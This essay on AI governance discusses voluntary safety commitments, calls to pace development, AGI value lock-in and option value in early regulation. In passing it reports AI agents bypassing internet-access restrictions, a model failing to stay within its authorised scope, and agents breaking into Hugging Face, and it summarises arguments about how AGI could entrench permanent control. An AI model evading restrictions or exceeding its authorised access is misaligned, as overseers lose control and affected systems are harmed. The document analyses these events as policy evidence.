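The companies have since agreed on dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would set up internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The board committees will also aim to meet by 31 January. So an auditor may start work a month before the company has settled the standards to audit against.

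The accord could matter even though it is voluntary. Auditors, safety teams and directors could become a group that defends it, as Pierson's theory of policy feedback would suggest. The signatories also accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. But this is the second set of such promises in a little over three years. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023, and Congress has not turned those into law.

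### Promises that companies can withdraw

The clearest test of a voluntary commitment is whether a company keeps it when doing so hurts its business. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and pledged to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

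The pledge lasted 29 months. Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, because a careful company that stops while others continue may do little for safety and lose its influence over the industry. But companies are most tempted to cut corners when they face competition, so a pledge that applies only when the company is comfortably ahead covers the cases where it is least needed.

SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic from withdrawing the pledge. The California law penalizes companies for secretly breaking the promises in their published frameworks, but it lets them change those frameworks openly. Even if Anthropic had put the pledge in its framework, it could have removed it by publishing a new version and giving its reasons.

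OpenAI, however, stopped work when no law required it to. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company had paused some of its training for two weeks after the July incident. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

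These decisions must have been expensive, and they are evidence against the cynical view that companies will never put safety before revenue. But they don't show that OpenAI's commitments will last. OpenAI had strong reasons to stop at the time, because its own agents had embarrassed it and officials were paying attention. It also decided for itself what to pause and will decide when to resume.

Two companies are too few to support a general rule, but each acted on its view of the situation at the time, and Anthropic's earlier pledge didn't constrain its later view. We should therefore expect a company to keep a voluntary commitment for as long as its reasons for making it still apply. A statute can outlast those reasons, which is an advantage only if the statute was a good idea in the first place. A legislature might take years to repeal an outdated pause that a company could end in a day.

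### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, to coordinate on how fast they advance, and to seek cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

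The case for pacing is that safeguards take time to develop, and competing companies don't have enough of it. But delay alone only postpones the risk. If a certain kind of system has a 10% chance of killing everyone whenever somebody first builds it, waiting a year leaves that chance unchanged. If researchers use the year to reduce the chance to 8%, the delay has a permanent effect, as in the example of the ten-year rule.

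The main argument against slowing down is that other developers may not. Suppose the leading developer can reduce its system's risk from 10% to 8% by waiting a year, but the delay might let a careless rival finish first with a system whose risk is 20%. If the chance of that is one in four, the overall risk with the delay is 11%, higher than the 10% without it. Waiting reduces the risk only if the chance is below one in six. These numbers are invented, but they show why Amodei wants coordination as well as restraint, and why people who agree about the danger can disagree about a pause.

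President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). He seems to have had foreign competition in mind. If other countries reasoned the same way, each would race because it expected the others to. Governments, unlike companies, can sign a treaty, which might change those expectations.

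Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole doesn't need to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's own decision to hold back a model. On this view, companies can deal with dangerous models one at a time, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. This works when a company's tests reveal the danger and the company is willing to accept the disadvantages of delaying alone. It offers little protection when the tests miss the danger or the company feels it can't wait.

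Coordination among companies can also conflict with competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, because such agreements usually raise prices and protect established firms. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, and that the regular meetings promised in the White House accord may raise similar concerns. The suspicion has some basis, since the companies calling for a slower pace are currently in the lead.

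An American AI developer that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, but if it agrees with them to slow down together, it risks being sued under competition law. A government could solve this problem by setting the pace of development itself or by exempting safety agreements from competition law. Either would need legislation that Congress hasn't passed.

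## Could advanced AI keep rules or values in place indefinitely?

The people who enforce today's rules retire, change their minds and lose elections. An institution run by AGI might do none of these things, so it could in principle keep a rule in force far longer than any government has lasted. It is much less clear that anyone will build such an institution, and most AI rules passed so far would do little to determine what it enforced.

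The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that totalitarian regimes last only if they find successors who still believe in them. In his view, these regimes have to expose future leaders to the outside world to keep up with their rivals, and this exposure demoralises those leaders. He concluded that we should worry most about technology that solves the succession problem and about movement towards a world government.

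In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could store a set of values without loss, that institutions run by AGI could keep pursuing those values, and that a dominant institution could stop anyone from interfering.

### Storing values without loss

Written laws preserve words but very little of what their authors thought. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem that a new technology has created. An AGI could preserve much more by discussing thousands of awkward cases with a rule's writers before the rule took effect. Centuries later, it could work out what they would have said about a new case. If scientists learn to copy a human brain in software, an institution could even store copies of the lawmakers' brains.

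Computers can protect the information that specifies these rules or values by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, the majority will be wrong about 0.03% of the time with three copies and about 0.001% with five. If the copies are on different continents, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

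This is the most secure part of the argument, but a perfectly preserved constitution has no effect if nobody obeys it.

### Keeping the institution loyal

Governments depend on soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse orders or join a coup. If AGI did all of these jobs, a government would not need human supporters. But developers would first have to make AGI that reliably pursues the goals they give it. They can't do this yet, as shown by the tests that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

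Finnveden and colleagues reply that lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of this problem. Human-level systems would be enough, their values would only have to be close to the intended ones, and an institution without competitors could use very slow and expensive methods. If developers never solve the problem, they expect AI systems with other goals to take control, so we still wouldn't return to ordinary politics.

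An AGI that starts out loyal might also change as it learns. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if the same is true of an AGI's values, new experiences could shift them. The institution could keep an untouched copy of the original AGI and start it up whenever a difficult case arose. Whoever told this copy what had happened since its creation could mislead it, so the institution would start several copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and let them compare their conclusions.

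AI systems that do routine work could return to a tested state every few days. Those that need long experience could be supervised by copies that have less experience and so have had less opportunity to drift.

The institution could also have many systems vote. If each of 11 systems has an independent 10% chance of drifting, the chance that a majority drifts is about 1 in 3,400. However, the systems may be near-copies of one another, and if a single argument persuades all of them, the vote gives no protection.

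Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a sufficiently cautious institution could hold on to incoherent values indefinitely by preventing anyone from examining them closely. It could keep its AI systems away from troublesome arguments, forbid research in philosophy, or even halt technological progress. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift, but admit that they can't identify and exclude every possible source of it.

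### Preventing disruption

If the institution also has uncontested military and economic power, it could probably stay in control, according to *AGI and Lock-in*, by stopping others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle space.

Natural disasters would not be much of a threat. The paper cites an estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying civilisation this century. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions do most of their worldwide damage by blocking sunlight, which would matter little to machines that run on nuclear power.

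As an extreme option, the institution could assign an AI to watch every person 24 hours a day. The paper estimates that enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person would cost $88,000 a year, and watching 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion, several times the annual output of the world economy. But the paper also reports that the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. A 300-fold fall would cut the annual cost to about $2.3 trillion, which a rich world government could afford. That fall would take a decade at the faster rate and about 32 years at the slower one.

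The authors think much less surveillance would probably be enough to keep rules or values in place. They add that even a dominant institution couldn't rule out a more powerful alien civilisation or the eventual exhaustion of usable resources.

### Feasible, but how likely?

Finnveden and colleagues argue that long-term stability is feasible, not that it is likely. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They also say it is possible that almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goals they couldn't later change. For example, if there were a 60% chance that such institutions are feasible, and a 10% chance that people would build one if they could, the probability of one being built would be 6%.

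Some people would have reasons to try to keep rules in place indefinitely. Many countries might want a permanent ban on weapons that could end civilisation. Leaders might also want more stability simply to survive, because AGI could squeeze decades of technological and political upheaval into a few years.

*Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill's 2025 essay, describes how a dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution that all military and police AIs must obey. If doubts arose about whether these systems still followed the constitution, the government could reload the original AGI and ask it. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

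Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, without a world government. Each would have to verify that the other's military AI systems would follow the treaty. That would take a much better understanding of how AI models work internally than anyone has now. The countries could then make promises that neither could later break, which might prevent a war.

Advanced AI could make a dictator's power last. MacAskill imagines Stalin staffing the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. MacAskill also thinks a dictator might not need to spy on citizens who were designed to approve of the regime.

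A longer life alone might not help dictators much. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Presumably most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging, in which case loyal machines would help them far more than good health would.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be either wonderful or worthless, with equal probability. Its variance would fall by a third if events before 2100 moved the odds to about 79 to 21. The odds could move in either direction, so a fall in variance isn't necessarily good. The estimate is a judgement, and someone who accepted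 every mechanism MacAskill describes could reasonably choose a much lower number.

### Can short-term control become permanent?

A group doesn't need the technology for permanent control when it first takes power. In MacAskill's account of "lock-in escape velocity", a group that secures 10 years of control can use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Whether this leads to permanent control depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls.

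If the risks of losing control in successive stages are *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on, the chance of keeping control through all of them is (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)… This product stays above zero only if the sum of the risks is finite and no single risk is 100%. If the first risk is 10% and each later one is half the one before, the sum is 20%, and the chance of keeping control for ever is about 81%. If the risk stays at 10%, the sum grows without limit and the chance of keeping control tends to zero.

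The table also includes a case in which the risk at each stage is 10% divided by the stage number, so it falls from 10% to 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. The sum of these risks also grows without limit, but very slowly.

| Risk in each stage | Still in control after 10 stages (about 10,000 years) | After 37 stages (over a trillion years) | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 35% | 2% | 0% |
| 10% divided by the stage number | 74% | 65% | 0% |
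| 10%, then halving | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In practice, it hardly matters whether control lasts literally forever. Even rulers who never get their risk of losing power below 10% per stage have a 35% chance of lasting 10,000 years, because each stage is twice as long as the last.

These assumptions are demanding. In the bottom row, the rulers' risk of losing power in the tenth stage is about 1 in 26 million per year. The estimate of natural risk that Finnveden and colleagues cite works out at about 1 in a million per year, so the regime would have to be about 26 times as safe from every threat, including its own mistakes, as civilisation now is from asteroids and volcanoes. This calculation gives no reason to think anyone can achieve permanent control.

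The risk might even rise with age. In *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson observes that large software systems become harder to change as their parts grow more dependent on one another, until somebody throws them away and starts again. He thinks that legal systems, firms and empires decay in similar ways and that a world government might too.

An AGI-run institution could try to avoid this by restoring its original systems. But the laws, factories and armies around those systems would have changed, and a restored system would have to learn how they now worked. Besides decay, there is the danger of a world government that is competent but has bad values. Hanson later admitted in *Beware Competent World Govt* that this was the most worrying case and that he had overlooked it.

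Short commitments could also grow into longer ones that we would welcome. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill imagines the leading country pausing frontier AI development for a month, then extending the pause whenever it needs more time to think. A one-month constitutional convention could likewise adopt a constitution for a year and then renegotiate it. Congress did repeatedly extend a three-year freeze on internet taxes until it became permanent, though not to gain more time for reflection.

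### From a statute of 2026 to the arrival of AGI

An ordinary statute can have permanent effects without lasting indefinitely itself, if it influences who controls AGI, or what they do with it, when lasting institutions become possible. If that happens in 2040, a statute from 2026 needs to matter for only 14 years.

Early AI rules could have lasting effects by changing who has power when AGI arrives. Exempting safety agreements from competition law might make development more careful, but it might also leave a few established companies in control of AGI. A public stake in those companies could give citizens some influence after they have lost the leverage that comes from working.

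If a company built AGI and kept it secret from the public, officials might still learn of it from the risk summaries that California's SB 53 requires. They could then object before the company, or a faction within it, became too powerful to stop.

Finally, people who write rules in a hurry copy old ones. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's executive order appeared in later laws and bills after the order was revoked, and people drafting an AGI-enforced constitution might borrow existing definitions of a "person" or a "developer". In MacAskill's similar example, the American founders' values could end up in institutions enforced by AGI. But the founders wrote a constitution for a whole country, which is a much more likely model than a state law on frontier AI.

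These routes are possible, but each has several uncertain steps. Suppose SB 53 or a successor has a 70% chance of being in force when AGI arrives, a 5% chance of then changing who controls the AGI, and a 20% chance that whoever controls the AGI sets up a lasting institution. The chance of a permanent effect would be 0.7%. If that effect is 60% likely to be good and 40% likely to be bad, the chance of a good permanent effect is 0.42% and the chance of a bad one is 0.28%, a difference of only 0.14 percentage points.

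These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks the whole future is at stake may still find 0.14 points very valuable. But the calculation suggests that a statute's durability is the smallest problem. Freitas-Groff's research bears on the 70%, but the 5% reduces the total most. For the disclaimer on California's political advertisements, the 5% would drop close to zero, however long the law lasted.

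### Does one power have to dominate?

Hanson's main criticism, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), is of MacAskill's earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that immortality leads neither to fixed values nor to world domination. Cities, firms and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values change greatly, and it is easy to imagine immortals competing with one another. So he thinks MacAskill must be assuming that one power with stable values takes over the world. The only scenario Hanson finds remotely adequate is Nick Bostrom's, in which a single AI quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity combined, and he is sceptical of it.

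Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in doesn't require such a sudden takeover, because most of the world's powers could agree to set up a dominant institution together. MacAskill's 2025 essay also describes how lock-in could happen without any dominant power. If defence became much easier than attack, several countries could each keep their own values in place. Distant star systems might be especially easy to defend, so whoever settled them first might be able to keep them.

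We don't know whether AGI would produce a dominant power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers it possible that competitors would soon catch up and governments would cope without much difficulty. The lead in AI capabilities has recently changed hands every couple of months, which is consistent with competitors catching up quickly. MacAskill expects small leads to matter much more once AI speeds up AI research, since a developer a few weeks ahead could then greatly extend its lead.

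Hanson is right that much depends on dominance, which matters for loyalty as well as for defence. An institution that keeps resetting its AI systems, bans unsettling ideas and holds back technology will grow more slowly than a rival that does not. Unless the institution is already dominant or very easy to defend, these safeguards against drift in its values could cause its defeat.

Hanson also warns that a central authority strong enough to prevent bad lock-in could easily cause it. MacAskill would like humanity to reflect for a long time before making irreversible decisions, but someone would have to stop impatient countries from going ahead. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could block every source of change except approved ones, such as democratic votes. But someone must still decide what counts as a democratic vote, and Louisiana kept holding elections after its 1898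 constitution disenfranchised most Black voters.

### Will the effects wash out?

Later events may cancel the effects of what we do now. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* models these as "exogenous nullifying events", after which the original choice no longer matters. If a country adopts an AGI-enforced constitution, a revolution that abolishes it would be one such event. If the country rejects the constitution, adopting it later would be another. So the choice makes a lasting difference only if both the constitution and its absence would have lasted.

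If these events occur at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance that the difference survives for *t* years is e^(−*rt*), and it lasts 1/*r* years on average. At a rate of 1% a year, it has a 37% chance of surviving a century and about a 0.005% chance of surviving a thousand years.

Tarsney applies the model to a donor choosing between public health and preventing extinction. A million dollars spent on public health buys about 10,000 years of healthy life. He assumes, very cautiously, that the same money spent on preventing extinction would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion. In one version of the model, people then settle other stars, so the value at stake grows roughly with the cube of time. Any constant *r* eventually outweighs this growth, but if *r* is small, the total value can become enormous before that happens.

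He concludes that preventing extinction looks better if we maximise expected value and accept tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs, but that on some plausible assumptions its advantage depends heavily on those probabilities.

The argument for AGI lock-in is in effect a claim that *r* could fall almost to zero. For ordinary laws, the rate seems to fall with time, as it did for the policies Freitas-Groff studied, but it is still far above one in a million per year. No government has lasted long enough to show that such a low rate is possible.

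Tarsney thinks the more plausible worry is that we may be unable to tell which of our choices, if any, will have effects that last forever. This is a serious problem for a legislator who hopes that SB 53 will influence an AGI constitution, and better technology for preserving constitutions doesn't help solve it.

### Is this century unusually influential?

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2022) once argued against the idea that we live at the most influential time in history. He said that the idea is extremely unlikely before we look at the evidence, and that people's ability to influence events has been growing and will probably continue to grow.

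*The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen, 2022) quotes the calculation behind the first reason. If people settle 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, a trillion trillion people could still be to come. A random one of them would have a one in a million trillion chance of being among the million most influential. For the second reason, MacAskill compared us with educated Europeans in 1600, who knew too little science to shape the distant future and held many moral views that we now reject. People in 2400 may see us the same way.

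Mogensen objects that the calculation simply assumes the trillion trillion people. Many who think our time is special do so because humanity might soon go extinct. If today's generation numbers 7.7 billion and has a one-in-ten chance of being humanity's last, each member's chance of being among the million most influential people is at least 1 in 77,000. He also points out that the argument from growing influence implies that we are already more influential than everyone before us.

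The first objection helps people who worry about lock-in less than it helps people who worry about extinction. If AGI fixes humanity's values this century and humanity then spreads across the galaxy, the trillion trillion people will exist, and the original calculation applies in full. A better reply is that we aren't a random sample of those people. We can see that nobody has yet settled another planet or built AGI, and very few of them will live at such a time. Since the values of a spreading civilisation might well be decided near its beginning, living this early is strong evidence that our position is unusual.

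MacAskill's 2025 estimate is also in tension with his earlier argument. If this century removes a third of the variance in the future's value, at most two other centuries can remove as much. He could reconcile the two by pointing out that he defined influence as the good someone can do by spending resources directly. A century could settle a great deal about the future while giving most people, including most legislators, very little say in the outcome.

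## Should governments regulate early, wait, or make rules that are easy to revise?

Legislators have to vote this year without knowing which of their votes will still matter in a thousand years. They often expect to understand a risk from AI much better in a few years, but this is a good reason to wait only if they will still be able to act then.

### What is an open choice worth?

Economists first studied this problem in decisions about wild land. Suppose a government can dam a canyon now, or leave it alone and decide later. If it builds the dam, it can never get the canyon back. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued that a government that expects to learn more about the canyon's worth should count that permanence against building now, even if it doesn't mind taking risks. Economists now call the value of keeping a choice open until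 more is known *option value*.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the model in two periods. He compares two ways of deciding what to do in the second period, if the government leaves the canyon alone in the first. It can find out what the canyon is worth and then pick the better use, or it can pick using today's averages. The option value is the difference between what it can expect from each:

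E[max(dam, canyon)] − max(E[dam], E[canyon])

E is the expected value. The difference is never negative, because a government can always ignore what it learns. But it is zero if the government learns nothing or can no longer act on what it learns.

In Arrow and Fisher's example, option value is a reason to protect the land rather than build the dam. Both sides of the AI debate can appeal to option value, because opponents of early rules see the rule as the irreversible step, since legislators may never repeal it, while supporters see the technology that way. The OECD notes that a policy's benefits and costs can both be irreversible. Costs are irreversible, for example, when people have to buy equipment that has no other use.

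### A rule that might be a mistake

Suppose a legislature is considering a rule against an AI risk that may not exist. The rule is worth +6 in each of two periods if the risk is real, and −4 in each if it isn't, because it then burdens people for no benefit. There is a 50% chance that the risk is real, and everyone learns whether it is after the first period.

- A permanent rule is worth 12 if the risk is real and −8 if it isn't, which averages 2.
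- Waiting is worth nothing in the first period. In the second, the legislature passes the rule only if the risk is real, which is worth 3 on average.
- A rule that the legislature can repeal is worth 1 on average in the first period and 3 in the second, or 4 in total.

Waiting is better than the permanent rule, even though the rule looks worthwhile on today's evidence. Having no rule in the first period gives up an expected benefit of 1. But waiting lets the legislature learn before it decides about the second period, which raises that period's expected benefit by 2, from 1 to 3.

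These figures assume that a legislature that waits can always regulate later. Let *q* be the probability that waiting makes later regulation impossible, perhaps because the industry has become too powerful or the harm has already happened. Waiting is then worth 3(1 − *q*). Let *r* be the probability that the legislature repeals a rule that turns out to be a mistake. Acting now is then worth 2 + 2*r*, which is better than waiting when 3*q* + 2*r* is more than 1.

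| Chance of repealing a mistaken rule (*r*) | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Waiting is better by 0.8 | Waiting is better by 0.2 | Acting is better by 0.7 |
| 0.4 | Waiting is better by 0.2 | Acting is better by 0.4 | Acting is better by 1.3 |
| 0.9 | Acting is better by 0.8 | Acting is better by 1.4 | Acting is better by 2.3 |

Two people can therefore agree about how likely a risk is and what a rule would cost, and still disagree about whether to pass the rule. Those who want early rules tend to think *q* is high, and those who want to wait tend to think *r* is low. The Collingridge dilemma arises when *q* is high but waiting is the only way to learn.

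The answer can differ from rule to rule. For California's disclaimer on political advertisements, *q* is low, because the legislature could pass it about as easily in 2030 as in 2024 unless a court ruled it out first. For a rule meant to prevent human extinction, *q* is at least the probability that extinction happens during the wait.

### Which is harder to change, a rule or its absence?

Much of what makes a law hard to repeal also makes a new one hard to pass, so the difficulty of repeal is a weaker reason for legislators to wait than it may seem. Most of the proposals that narrowly failed in the referendums Freitas-Groff studied were still not law a century later.

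Suppose the legislature has the same probability *s* of failing to repeal a mistaken rule as of failing to pass a necessary one. Acting now is worth 4 − 2*s* and waiting is worth 3 − 3*s*, so acting is better by 1 + *s* for any *s*. If the risk has only a 30% chance of being real, waiting is better by the same amount. The break-even point is a 40% chance, which is also the point at which the rule becomes worth having for the first period alone.

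If rules and their absence are equally hard to change, that difficulty makes it more important to choose correctly on today's evidence, but it doesn't favor either option. Lock-in is a reason to prefer one only if one is harder to change than the other.

The absence of an AI rule is often harder to change than a rule, because nobody has to vote to keep it and companies build their businesses around it. People who would benefit from a rule may not know they are missing anything. But a rule can also acquire defenders, so which is harder to change will vary from case to case.

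Waiting also helps only if better evidence arrives. If the legislature knows no more in the second period, waiting is worth 1 and even the permanent rule is worth 2. People who want to wait should therefore say what they expect to learn and how. Some of the evidence may be available only if there is a rule, since companies have little reason to report embarrassing accidents unless a law requires it.

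### Bad rules last too

Early rules can be bad ones, though warnings about lock-in often assume they will be good. In *Radical Optionality*, the lawyers Winter and Bullock (2026) give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to regulate home taping. Personal computers made most of the act obsolete almost at once. They also suggest that overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that nuclear plants could have prevented.

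The 1992 Act is not very worrying, since an obsolete law can stay on the books without doing much harm. Nuclear power is a much better example for critics of early rules. Supporters of early rules can reply that American reactor rules got much stricter after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, over twenty years after the first commercial plants opened, so some of the damage came from regulating late and in alarm. But utilities were already cancelling reactors before the accident, so late regulation can't explain all of it.

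Early rules may also favour established companies. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* argues that governments have incentives to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense, so sensible AI rules will come with many harmful ones. This is a serious objection to licences, which large companies can afford but new ones may not be able to get.

The argument that early rules reduce competition is weaker against rules that apply only to the largest developers, such as the strictest duties in California's SB 53. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. Having no rules doesn't guarantee competition, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model.

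### Does worrying about the long run crowd out the present?

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote the position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. They criticise arguments that multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost infinite number of future lives, because no harm to people alive today can then matter as much. The arithmetic makes the probabilities look like measurements, but they are personal judgements.

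They also think this way of setting priorities suits AI companies. A company can publicly worry about extinction without hurting its business, because it keeps its profits if AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if AI doesn't. Meanwhile, discrimination, data centres' water use and the treatment of workers who train AI get less attention.

The best reply is that the case for reducing extinction risk doesn't depend on counting future lives. As the ten-year rule example showed, even a risk far below 1% a year could be worth a legislator's time for the sake of people already alive.

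It is also unclear how much crowding out happens. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, but this doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to accountability work. California enacted SB 53, on catastrophic risks, in 2025 and the "No Robo Bosses Act" in 2026, so a legislature can pass both kinds of law.

Loi and colleagues also consider the long run. They suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against existential threats, and they consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI. If they are right, this is a reason to make early rules on surveillance, elections and discrimination.

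### What if AI is a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the need to hurry. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that people will adopt AI gradually, as they adopted earlier general-purpose technologies. They say an organisation won't trust a system with important decisions until the system has worked well on less important ones. In slides about the paper, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

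Some writers call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements effectively ruled out an impact. Waiting to regulate has option value when research can resolve uncertainty in this way. However, studying YR4 did not make it more likely to hit the Earth, whereas researchers may not be able to find out whether a very capable AI is dangerous until somebody builds it.

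Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can put meaningful probabilities on AI catastrophes, because there are no similar past events or precise model to base them on. They would presumably reject the even odds in the example above. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. They want governments to build resilience, the capacity to deal with harm, through early warning systems, accident reports, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. They oppose trying to confine powerful AI to a few licensed companies, which they think would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

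They admit that some of their other proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they ask policymakers to be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. By Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, releasing an open model is therefore more like building the dam, which is also hard to undo, than leaving the canyon alone.

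Supporters of early rules can also argue that the dangers don't depend on how quickly customers adopt AI. The writer Thompson, who admires the essay, describes the opposing view that AI will soon write its own successors in a cycle of self-improvement. AI companies could start such a cycle even if no hospital or bank adopted their technology. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 hadn't first earned trust on smaller tasks, and nobody had given them access to the systems they entered.

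Someone who accepts the whole argument could still support many early rules. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out that the argument doesn't extend to laws on harms AI already causes, including deepfakes and lost jobs. Resilience can also come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor's later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, discusses why governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

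### Do governments get only one shot?

In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that the choice between acting too soon and acting too late is a false one, because governments can change a rule once they understand the problem better. They compare today's regulators to the authorities who worried that passengers on early steam trains would suffocate at over 20 miles an hour, but neglected the danger of exploding boilers. They want rules to be as tentative as our knowledge, and regulators to keep adjusting them as they collect evidence.

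They don't think governments should do nothing in the meantime. They say waiting is also a decision, and compare it to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up. In the terms of the example, they want to raise *r* so that acting early is safe.

Supporters of tentative rules concede that it is hard to keep rules open to revision. Agreement is often difficult to reach and institutions favour stability, so rules tend to persist even when new evidence counts against them. Supporters of strict early rules can add that, for a few risks, governments have only one chance to get the rules right. Unlike a bad rule on hiring software, which a government can correct in 2030, a rule that fails to prevent extinction can never be corrected. Whether tentative rules are enough for the other risks depends on whether anyone can design them so that people actually revise them.

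### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters therefore need a majority to keep the law, instead of critics needing one to repeal it, as they would with an ordinary law.

In the two-period example, suppose a bad rule with a sunset clause always expires, but a good one also has a 30% chance of lapsing because legislators are busy or divided. The sunset rule is then worth 3.1, compared with 2.4 for an ordinary rule with a 20% chance of repeal. If the chance of a good rule lapsing rises above about 53%, the ordinary rule is better. Sunset clauses therefore suit rules that are doubtful and not very urgent, but are riskier for rules against catastrophes, where even a short lapse might be disastrous.

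American surveillance law shows that a law can be hard to change even when it has an expiry date. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows agencies to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, which also captures messages from Americans in contact with them. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date, and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. For almost two decades, lawmakers from both parties have tried to make agents get specific court approval before searching for an American's information, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). They have never succeeded, although Congress tightened the rules on searches in 2024.

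The next deadline came in April 2026. *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that House leaders failed to pass a five-year extension, then an 18-month one, and settled after 2 a.m. for one that lasted until the end of the month. Congress then added about six more weeks. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 218 to 198, and Section 702 lapsed the next day.

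But the surveillance continued. International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that a court order from March allows it until March 2027. The same court reportedly objected to search tools that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approval. The government had to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September, but in late October two senators complained that the ruling was still secret. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* reports that in November over two dozen groups asked Congress not to slip a renewal into the annual defence bill.

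The expiry date gave reformers repeated chances to bargain, and in 2026 they blocked a renewal. But members often had to choose between keeping the existing programme and having none, and enough of them always feared losing it. Members are also supposed to review a law whose worst problems they may not be allowed to read about.

Other sunset clauses have a similar record. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, included 16 surveillance provisions that were due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It renewed the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020.

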